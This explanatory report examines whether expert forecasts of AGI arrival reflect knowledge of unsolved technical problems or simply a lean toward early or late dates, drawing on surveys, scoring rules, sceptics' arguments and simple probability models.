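# Do expert forecasts of AGI reflect knowledge of unsolved problems, or optimism and pessimism?

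## What experts are asked about AGI, and how far apart their answers lie

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most cognitive work. Most researchers think no such system exists yet, and surveys of when they expect one go back to at least 2009. The answers have always varied widely. In 2026, well-informed people named dates from 2027 to the end of the century, and some said AGI was already here.

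Governments and firms plan around these dates, as do students choosing a career, so the source of the disagreement matters. If one researcher says 2030 and another says 2060, the second may know, for example, that AI still lacks an ability AGI requires and that nobody has a good idea how to supply it. Such a missing ability or method is an open problem, and the thirty-year gap would then reflect knowledge of open problems. But both may have read the same papers and differ only in that one leans early and the other late. In this report, optimism means leaning early and pessimism means leaning late, whether or not the forecaster thinks AGI would be good. Someone who dreads AGI can still give an early date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, wrote in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, now looked likely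 in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

A duller explanation comes before both of these. The two researchers may have answered different questions.

### What a timeline contains

People in the field call a forecast of AGI's arrival a "timeline." A full timeline gives, for each year, the probability that AGI will have arrived by then. The single date in headlines is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will have arrived.

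*My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, where AGI means AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The median is 2034, but the forecast makes AGI as likely to come after 2045 as by 2027. Its author's reasons for the late dates are partly technical and partly closer to temperament. AI could stall on a specific problem, such as continuous learning and memory. For dates past 2045, he allows that he may be wrong about everything and admits to over-applying a rule of thumb that nothing dramatic ever happens.

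In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated two sources of variation in a large set of AI forecasts. Differences between forecasters made up 51% of the total, and each forecaster's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. The questions covered many things besides AGI, such as electricity use and drug sales, so the split may not hold for AGI arrival dates. Still, it is a reason to be careful when comparing single dates, because a researcher who says 2030 and one who says 2060 may each give the other's date a respectable probability.

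The answers can differ greatly depending on the probability asked about. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers for the time until machines could do every job were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance.

### What has to arrive

That 2016 survey was the first of four by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rather than AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical tasks such as wiring a house or operating on a patient, so HLMI requires good robots as well as good software. The question excludes tasks for which being human is itself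 the qualification, such as jury service. It also concerns "feasibility, not adoption", so a machine counts if somebody could build it, even if nobody buys it.

Other respondents answer a question about full automation of labour, when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents' forecasts for the two milestones are decades apart, although Grace and colleagues point out that the two should fall close together because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Nobody has established why the forecasts differ so much, though the wording of the questions may explain part of the gap.

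The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system on the market that can beat a professional at the 90th percentile of human performance (as of 2025) in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same article describes the milestone differently, as a commercial system that surpasses top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who quotes the institute's date has to choose between these definitions, because top human performance is a higher bar than the 90th percentile, while "the vast majority of tasks" is arguably a lower bar than every occupation.

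Even when people have the same kind of AI in mind, they can be forecasting different events. The Astral Codex Ten author distinguishes between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them, and gives only a 50% chance that the gap is shorter than ten years. Two people with identical beliefs about the technology could therefore give dates a decade apart if one is forecasting capability and the other adoption.

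### Who answers, and under what conditions

AI Impacts surveys domain experts, who are chosen for their knowledge of a subject, not their forecasting record. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. The 2022 survey drew on two conferences, and the 2023 survey on six conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the first three surveys had 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and had 1,580 respondents left after removing people they had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because those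 companies publish less at these venues than they used to.

Respondents are randomly assigned one of two question formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, they estimate how many years it will take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they estimate the probability of HLMI within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The format alone shifts the forecast dates. For the 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average curve crosses 50% as the group's median year.

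Nothing in this procedure rewards accuracy. Most of the dates are too far off for anyone to collect a prize, and AI Impacts publishes the survey answers without names, so a wrong answer can't hurt a respondent's public reputation. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants. Its report lists 89 superforecasters, who had shown forecasting skill, and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of catastrophe. Some other published accounts reverse the two numbers. Participants forecast alone at first and then in teams, where they exchanged written arguments and could revise their forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would settle within a few years. On longer-term questions,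 they instead rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers.

A superforecaster is someone with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Murphy and colleagues apply the label to people who finished in the top 2% in some year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Those contests dealt mostly with geopolitics, so success in them shows that a person handles probabilities well but is little evidence of whether that person can tell a promising training method from an unpromising one.

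The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), began in June 2025 and surveys its participants every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists, and the organisers put the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Panelists also explain their forecasts in written rationales. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds, though the average expert rationale was only 92 words long. Some of the questions resolve within a year or two, so the panel is also building a track record that anyone can check.

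The panel settles its largest questions by a kind of vote. For AGI, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree, at some time before 2100, that AGI exists, and for the year in which they would agree. A panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to agree should therefore give a later year than the one in which they expect AGI to arrive.

This sort of question is easy to misreport. Murphy and colleagues first wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. After critics objected, they updated their Effective Altruism Forum post, *introducing leap the longitudinal expert ai panel*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that progress has been rapid. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

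### How to score a forecast

LEAP asked experts to forecast the best accuracy AI would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert said 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which showed that the 2026 forecast was too low.

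For events that either happen or don't, the usual measure is the Brier score. Take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability and $o$ is the outcome. Someone who gave 70% to an event that happened scores $(0.7 - 1)^2 = 0.09$. If the event had not happened, the score would be $0.7^2 = 0.49$. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. A forecaster's record is their average score over many questions.

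Calibration is a narrower measure of how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibrated forecasts can still be useless. If five of ten events happen, a forecaster who says 50% each time is perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.25. Another forecaster says 80% for the five that happen and 20% for the five that don't. She is less well calibrated, since all her 80% events happen, but her forecasts are useful and her score is better, at 0.04.

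This kind of scoring works badly for AGI dates, because AGI arrives only once. In 2023 the combined AI Impacts forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. If 2027 passes without it, that forecast scores 0.01, and a forecaster who had said 60% scores 0.36. That gap is weak evidence of skill, because it comes from a single event and things with a 60% chance fail to happen two times in five. Judging people who forecast AGI therefore requires relying on their record with other questions and assuming that their skill carries over.

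### Where the dates stood at the end of 2026

| Who, and when they answered | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | AI researchers so good that a company would rather keep them alone than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
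| Leaders of the main AI laboratories, as summarised in 2025 by Murphy and colleagues | Human-level or superhuman AI, without a common definition | 2026–2029 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 (Portfolio) | HLMI: machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panelists agree that AGI exists: better than 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs, at limited cost | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
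| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Full automation of labour: machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

Much of this spread appears even within a single survey. AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI at 2042 and full automation of labour at 2098, though the two questions ought to have almost the same answer. That 56-year gap is nearly twice the gap between the researcher who says 2030 and the one who says 2060. Greater knowledge of machine learning is unlikely to explain it, since both figures come from the same pool of researchers.

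LEAP's median date of 2050 also sounds earlier than it is, because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts give that an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. They put three quarters of the conditional probability before 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s and reaches about 60% by 2065. These estimates are rough because they multiply one group median by another, but the unconditional date is the better comparison with AI Impacts' 2042. It widens the gap between the two groups from eight years to about fifteen, even though AI Impacts set the harder task by including physical work.

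The dates of the forecasts also matter, because AI Impacts' respondents answered almost two years before the AI Futures Project did. Much of the latest change in forecasts followed one report, released on 5 November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) named the report as the biggest single reason for their new dates. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030.

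Three months earlier, the group's most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance to an AI speed-up as large as the one the group now infers from METR's figures. If that inference is right, that forecast's Brier score is at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. But METR's range for the total speed-up is wide, at 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. Mother Jones also reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders have to take part of the revision on trust.

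Readers of the same report still disagreed about dates. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought forecasts were right to move earlier, but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He thought many of the people now revising their forecasts should have done so months before, based on what the companies had already said about their own pace.

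A small poll from October 2026 bears more directly on open problems. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI, and Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported the answers. AGI here meant a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of those who answered, 22.3% said that it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. 52.4% said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 19 of the 103 must have believed both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI already exists or is at most five years away. The sample is too small for the percentages to be reliable, but those 19 did not give a late date even though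 they believed a large problem was unsolved.

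## The argument that later forecasts come from knowing the open problems

Those 19 researchers hold a position that makes little sense to some of their colleagues. If a large problem is unsolved and nobody knows how to solve it, a person who understands the problem ought to expect a long wait. People who reason this way rarely write out every step, but they need four premises:

1. AGI requires solutions to problems that present methods can't solve.
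2. Some researchers understand these problems better than others do.
3. That understanding is why they give later dates.
4. The number of years they add is about right.

Someone can accept that the open problems are real, and that some people understand them better than others, but still doubt that this understanding helps them forecast when AGI will arrive. A researcher may know exactly why an AI system fails at a task and have no idea whether fixing it will take two years or thirty.

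### What the sceptics think is missing

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has given one of the most specific versions of the argument. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what would take a decade to accomplish. Karpathy had in mind AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, becoming good enough that a manager would use one like an employee or an intern. He said the agents of the time weren't intelligent enough, coped badly with anything other than text, and couldn't operate a computer properly. They also lacked continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. A language model starts every session from the same point, whereas a person seems to store the day's events in memory during sleep.

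His other reason came from his own work. He had just written nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small imitation of ChatGPT, and AI coding tools had been little help. He had written his own routine for coordinating eight processors, but the tools kept suggesting the standard one. He concluded that models are poor at code nobody has written before. AI research needs a lot of such code, so he doubted that AI would soon speed up its own development, and he told Patel that this was why his timelines were "a bit longer". If METR is right that AI has since roughly doubled the pace of development at Anthropic, this reason is weaker now.

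Karpathy's date for AGI is less exact than the headlines suggest. Patel's title describes AGI as "still a decade away", while Fortune (2025) reported "at least a decade", which is a lower bound. In the conversation, Karpathy gave a decade as the time needed to make agents work. He said afterwards that ten years to AGI should sound highly optimistic. His forecast is most safely read as 2035 or later.

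Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong starting point for human-level AI. In 2022 he gave the example of what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. He believed no text explains that the object moves with the table, so a model trained on text would never learn it. Language models could answer the question within a year. His wider claim is that AI needs a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets a system predict the results of its actions and use those predictions to plan. In 2024 he said human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade.

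The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since at least 2018 that deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, needs too much data and generalises poorly beyond its training examples. He also thinks it has no reliable way to handle abstract structure or cause and effect, and he wants to combine it with older, rule-based methods. He is known more for ruling out dates for AGI than for predicting one. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029.

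Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has argued that machines still need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language understanding of a four-year-old, the dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. For Martin Ford's 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, he estimated a 50% chance that AGI would exist by 2200.

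*Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, is mainly about four fallacies behind early dates. Researchers treat success at a narrow task as a first step toward general intelligence. They assume that whatever is easy for people will be easy for machines, although walking through a cluttered room has proved harder to automate than chess. They apply words such as "understand" to programs that do something much more limited. They also assume that intelligence happens entirely in the brain, so a machine could have it without anything like a body. Mitchell gives no date, and her argument doesn't support a late one in particular, since a poor understanding of intelligence would make any date unreliable, whether it is ten years away or a hundred.

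These five people agree that something important is missing, yet the dates they give or imply range from the early 2030s to 2200. LeCun's upper figure is about 2034 and Karpathy's lower bound is 2035. Both are earlier than the AI Impacts respondents' 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and LEAP's 2050. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but these two forecasts, from two of the best-known technical sceptics, may be earlier than the average surveyed researcher's. They seem late mainly in comparison with forecasts from the heads of AI companies.

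Bouchard (2025) makes a far more confident late forecast in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, putting the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. Bouchard defines general intelligence by the ability to learn quickly from very little data, and compares people with AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar studied many human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have about 23 years of total playing time, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

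Most of Bouchard's essay argues that giving AI 2,500 times more experience won't work. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that companies would need five times the electricity the world generates in a year to expand reinforcement learning, one form of training, by as much again as they already had. For many skills, there is also hardly any data. Few psychotherapists record their sessions, for instance, because of privacy. AI also learns much less well from video than from text, despite years of research.

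Bouchard's essay also shows how much the argument for later forecasts depends on the claim that present methods can't solve the open problems. Karpathy, who shares many of the same worries, expects that AI in ten years will probably still be a giant neural network, trained in broadly the same way but with better data, hardware and algorithms. He calls the remaining problems "tractable". If he is right, a large open problem may take years of engineering but not require a new kind of AI.

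### Whether those who know the gaps best give later dates

The views of Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki are hard to reconcile with the argument. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Amodei runs Anthropic and Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. All three have been AI researchers, and they don't deny that current systems lack important abilities. Hassabis has named continual learning and long-term planning, and Karpathy would agree with at least the first. Yet in January 2025 Hassabis said AGI was probably three to five years away, and Amodei expected "powerful capabilities" in two or three. That October, Pachocki set out OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is a goal rather than a forecast, but it suggests that he doesn't think such a system is decades away.

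Researchers at these companies also know things outsiders don't, including which experiments worked and how the next models are performing. Anthropic withheld this kind of knowledge when it redacted evidence from METR's report as proprietary. If understanding the gaps made people give later dates, many people at the leading laboratories should give late ones. The laboratories' leaders have a commercial interest in early dates, so their forecasts are weak evidence that AGI is near, but they are better evidence that a person can know the gaps in detail and still not give a late date.

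A defender of the argument could answer that laboratory researchers know the wrong things. Marcus studied how children learn, Brooks has spent decades making robots work in people's homes, and Mitchell's criticisms draw on psychology. Perhaps people with these backgrounds see problems that someone who trains language models doesn't notice. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes "well informed" to mean informed about human cognition or robotics, and the two camps disagree about whether AGI requires that knowledge.

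Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a technology arrives when the best-informed project learns how to build it, whatever the average researcher knows. Three months before the physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor, he could see how to do it, but most other people could not, and to them it would still have looked decades away. On this view, an outsider's list of open problems may include some that the leading project has already solved.

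One reader, who expects AGI later than Yudkowsky does, replied that this is true but incomplete. If a laboratory were close to AGI, some sign of it would probably appear in published work, so the lack of signs is still weak evidence that AGI is not close. This evidence is weaker if the companies now publish less.

Karpathy's own history suggests that even people at the leading project may not know what is missing. In OpenAI's early years, he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, an effort he told Patel was "way too early". The agent tried things more or less at random and succeeded too rarely to learn from its successes. Developers first needed large language models, which give an agent a useful understanding of what is on the screen, and then had to build agents on top of them. OpenAI's researchers could see that their agents didn't work, but they learned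 what was missing only afterwards. Likewise, some items on today's lists of open problems may turn out not to matter, and a problem that nobody has listed may block progress.

### Knowing the likely solutions

People who know an open problem well usually also know how others are trying to solve it. Patel suggested to Karpathy that continual learning might emerge if developers trained models over many sessions and rewarded them for remembering what was useful. He compared this to language models' ability to pick up a new task from examples in a prompt, which emerged from training on text without anyone designing it. Karpathy wasn't convinced, but he proposed that after a session, a model could go over what happened, write practice material and use it to adjust a small part of its network, perhaps separately for each user. He also saw early hints of progress on very long memory in a new model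 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Suppose two researchers both know that continual learning is missing, but one has also seen Karpathy's proposal work in a small trial. Her additional knowledge should lead her to give an earlier date than her colleague, or a later one if she had seen the trial fail. Technical knowledge can therefore move a forecast either way, but the argument includes only knowledge that makes dates later. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, for example, moved their dates forward in November 2026 because of technical information they learned from METR.

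It is also hard to tell whether the open problems led the forecaster to a late date or the forecaster started with the date. Karpathy's forecast supports the argument fairly well, because he named a specific weakness and said that it lengthened his timelines. The order is less clear with Bouchard, who began with the impression that the usual stories about near-term AGI were impossible, raised objections, found the answers poor and concluded that the first impression had been right. That may be sound reasoning, but someone who started with the opposite impression could have gone through the same steps and found the objections poor.

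### From a feeling of difficulty to a number of years

Patel then asked Karpathy why he predicted a decade rather than one year or fifty. Karpathy said the answer came partly from intuition. He had spent about 15 years watching people in AI make predictions and seeing the results, and the remaining problems seemed to him solvable but difficult. He said, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me."

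This is an honest answer, and experience of past predictions has some value. But the number does not come from the list of problems. Karpathy's account of continual learning, for example, gives no basis for estimating whether solving it will take three years or twelve.

Yudkowsky thinks researchers' sense of how hard their work is is almost useless for dating AGI. According to him, the heads of research labs who wrote in 2017 that AGI was decades away usually gave three reasons, all about the present. They didn't know how to build it, their current work was already very hard, and the systems they worked with were still stupid. He argued that tools improve so fast that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. (The five-year figure came from Twitter replies by people whose credentials he didn't know, though it matched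 his own impression.) Researchers at the frontier never notice the work getting easier, he argued, because companies pay them to do whatever is still hard, so their work will feel just as difficult when AGI is three years away as when it is thirty years away.

He cites historical cases of experts who were too pessimistic about their own fields. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1933, when physicists had to split atoms laboriously by bombarding them with other particles, Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". In 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he led the first one.

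But these cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Fermi gave a 10% chance that a chain reaction was possible, and events that unlikely do sometimes happen. Leo Szilard, who worked with him, had filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, so at least one person at the centre of the field took the idea seriously well before it worked. Yudkowsky also mentions a second Fermi forecast, that nuclear power was fifty years off, but admits that he has lost the citation. The main weakness is that he picked technologies that arrived sooner than an expert expected, when others have taken longer. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades, and no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid today.

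Yudkowsky would accept part of this argument. He points out that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. He claims that the forecast sounds the same whether the technology is near or decades away, so a listener learns very little from it. The same reasoning counts against confident early dates, and he says most talk of AGI being near doesn't rest on a model of future progress either.

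Another reader's reply explains how a forecaster can look foolish without having made a mistake. If you roll a 20-sided die until it shows a 1, the average wait is 20 rolls, and it remains 20 however many rolls have already failed. Even just before the 1 appears, the right forecast is still "20 more rolls on average". If AGI depends on a breakthrough that could come in any year with roughly equal probability, then Wright-style errors are unavoidable, and experts who say "twenty years" right up to the end may be reasonable. This defends the forecasters but gives little support to the argument that later forecasts come from knowing the open problems. Rolling a 1 doesn't depend on solving a series of problems, so a player who had studied the die for 15 years would give the same forecast as a beginner.

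As a more practical test, Yudkowsky asked a conference panel, most of whose members agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered, both tentatively. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them. The other said that AI would not reach 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best results then were around 50 to 60%, and a paper soon reported about 70%, which was rapid progress but still below the forecast's threshold. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who can rule out AGI for decades should find it easy to rule out smaller things for two years. That doesn't quite follow, since a doctor can be sure that a baby won't walk this month without knowing which day it will first sit up. But people who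 give late dates because of specific open problems should at least be able to name some results that those problems will prevent in the near future.

The same difficulty arises in a footnote about learning from video, which the essay treats as necessary for AGI. Bouchard writes that "we have no idea when it will be solved." If so, it might be solved in three years, and it is hard to see how this problem could support a probability below 1 in 1,000. Bouchard answers that people usually expect AGI soon because of recent progress, and that this reason fails if the progress came from scaling and scaling can't produce AGI. That is a good objection to confident early dates, but it leaves the date unknown. Bouchard also says that people who simply admitted they had no idea would have drawn no complaint.

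### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the history of nuclear missiles, argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that it is an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most. A reading-group blog post, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), describes the pattern he proposed instead, using claims about missile accuracy. The people who produced the accuracy figures were often unsure of them, because they knew how the figures were made. People who relied on the figures without producing them were more confident. The most doubtful were people alienated from the whole programme, such as the 1964 presidential candidate Barry Goldwater, who preferred bombers. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle, which gives the trough its name.

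If AI follows this pattern, the engineers who train models should have more doubts than the executives and investors who depend on them, and critics who favour a different approach, such as LeCun and Marcus, should have the most. Doubt alone would then not show whether someone knows the technology intimately or rejected it long ago. The comparison has limits because MacKenzie was writing about confidence in a technology, not in a forecast, and a late forecast such as Bouchard's can be very confident.

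The blog post objects that the graph mixes political distance with distance from the work, since Goldwater's distance from the missile programme was partly political. Myanna Lahsen, who interviewed and observed climate modellers, found that the producers of climate models were hard to separate from the users, and were sometimes worse than users at spotting flaws in their own models. Both objections apply to AI. Hassabis and Amodei direct research and also sell the results, so they belong in two places on the graph. If Lahsen's finding carries over, an outside critic could be right about a weakness that the system's builders have missed. That helps the defender of late dates, but it also means that closeness to the work is a poor guide to who is well informed.

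### Inferring knowledge from a late date

Even if well-informed researchers do tend to give later dates, it doesn't follow that a researcher who gives a late date is probably well informed. Suppose that 30% of researchers understand the open problems well. Of these, 60% give late dates, compared with 50% of everyone else. In a group of 1,000, there are 300 well-informed researchers, of whom 180 give late dates. Of the other 700, 350 do. The chance that someone with a late date is well informed is therefore

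$$\frac{180}{180 + 350} \approx 34\%$$

In this example, informed people are more likely to say "late", but hearing a late date raises the chance that someone is well informed by only four percentage points, from 30% to 34%. Someone who gives an early date still has about a 26% chance of being well informed.

The numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on the 60%. Even if all 300 well-informed researchers gave a late date, 350 others would too, and the chance that a late forecaster was well informed would be 46%. For that chance to exceed half, informed researchers would have to be more than 2.3 times as likely as the rest to give a late date.

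## Turning a list of unsolved problems into a date

Suppose a well-informed researcher has a correct list of open problems. To get a year from the list, she has to estimate how long each problem will take and whether researchers can work on them all at once or must finish one before starting the next. A single advance might solve several problems, developers might find a way around one of them, research may speed up, and there may be problems that nobody has listed yet. Two people who agree on every item in the list can still give dates decades apart because they differ on these points.

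### One list and three dates

In a simple model, AGI arrives once researchers have solved a list of four problems. As with the 20-sided die, each problem's chance of being solved is the same every year, however long people have already worked on it. The time until a problem is solved then follows an exponential distribution. If the average wait is 8 years (an invented figure), the chance of a solution in any one year is about 12%.

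In the quickest case, one advance solves all four. The chance that it comes within $t$ years is $1 - e^{-t/8}$, which reaches one half at

$$t = 8\ln 2 \approx 5.5 \text{ years}$$

This median is shorter than the 8-year average because a few very long waits pull the average up.

Now suppose the problems have nothing to do with each other, and separate teams work on them in parallel. AGI then has to wait for the slowest team. The chance that all four have finished is the product of four equal chances, so the median comes from

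$$\left(1 - e^{-t/8}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad t = -8\ln\left(1 - 2^{-1/4}\right) \approx 14.7 \text{ years}$$

In the slowest case, nobody can start on a problem until the one before it is out of the way, and the four waits add up. Writing $x$ for $t/8$, the chance of finishing within $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-x}\left(1 + x + \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{x^3}{6}\right)$$

This equation has no simple exact solution, but a median of 29.4 years is easy to check. It gives $x = 3.675$, so $e^{-x}$ is 0.0253 and the bracket is 19.7, and their product is 0.50.

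The same list gives 2032, 2041 or 2056, counting from the end of 2026. The table also shows what happens if research goes twice as fast, which halves every wait, or if the list was missing a fifth problem that also takes 8 years on average. In the first two rows, a separate team works on the fifth problem alongside the rest. In the last row, researchers take the five problems one at a time.

| How the problems relate | Median wait | Research twice as fast | With a fifth problem |
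|---|---|---|---|
| One advance solves the original four | 5.5 years (2032) | 2.8 years (2029) | 9.8 years (2036) |
| Independent, in parallel | 14.7 years (2041) | 7.4 years (2034) | 16.4 years (2043) |
| Each waits for the last | 29.4 years (2056) | 14.7 years (2041) | 37.4 years (2064) |

The year 2041 appears twice. One forecaster could reach it by assuming that researchers work on the problems in parallel at today's speed, and another by assuming that they must solve them one after another at twice that speed. Their dates would match even though they disagree about whether the problems can be solved in parallel and how fast research will go.

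The fifth problem adds less than two years to the wait in the parallel case, but only because it is no harder than the others. If it takes 30 years on average, the median wait rises to 26.2 years, which moves the date to 2053. A forecaster who suspects her list is missing a problem therefore has to guess how hard that problem is, and studying the known problems won't help her much.

If AGI turns out not to need one of the original four problems solved, the estimate for the parallel case falls to 12.6 years. If the four are alternative routes to AGI, so that solving any one is enough, the median is 1.4 years.

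Even a forecaster who knew that the parallel case was right and that 8 years was the true average would still be very uncertain about the date. AGI would have a 10% chance of arriving within 6.6 years and a 10% chance of taking more than 29.2 years, a range from 2033 to 2056.

### Ten steps to 2043

The fullest published calculation of this kind is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an essay contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, so at least one person at a leading laboratory thought AGI was very unlikely within twenty years.

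Under their demanding definition, transformative AGI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than $25 an hour, and it must be in large-scale use by 2043. They list ten things that have to happen first and give each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. They repeat the exercise for 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
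| Someone invents a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by advising caution | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't stop it | 70% | 90% |
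| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't stop it | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

The 40% for fast learning comes from the argument that some learning has to happen in sequence. People take 20 to 30 years to learn a skilled job, mostly by trying things and adjusting, and a faster computer doesn't necessarily shorten that. An AI chef that has to learn from each soufflé before baking the next can't bake a hundred faster than a human chef. By this argument, without a new way of training, AGI invented just before 2043 might not produce working chemists and lawyers until about 2073.

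The lowest figure, 16%, is for cost. They estimate that matching a human brain on 2023 hardware would cost about $1 million an hour, so the price has to fall by a factor of roughly 100,000. They expect better hardware to cut it by at most a factor of 100 within 15 years, so the rest would have to come from more efficient software.

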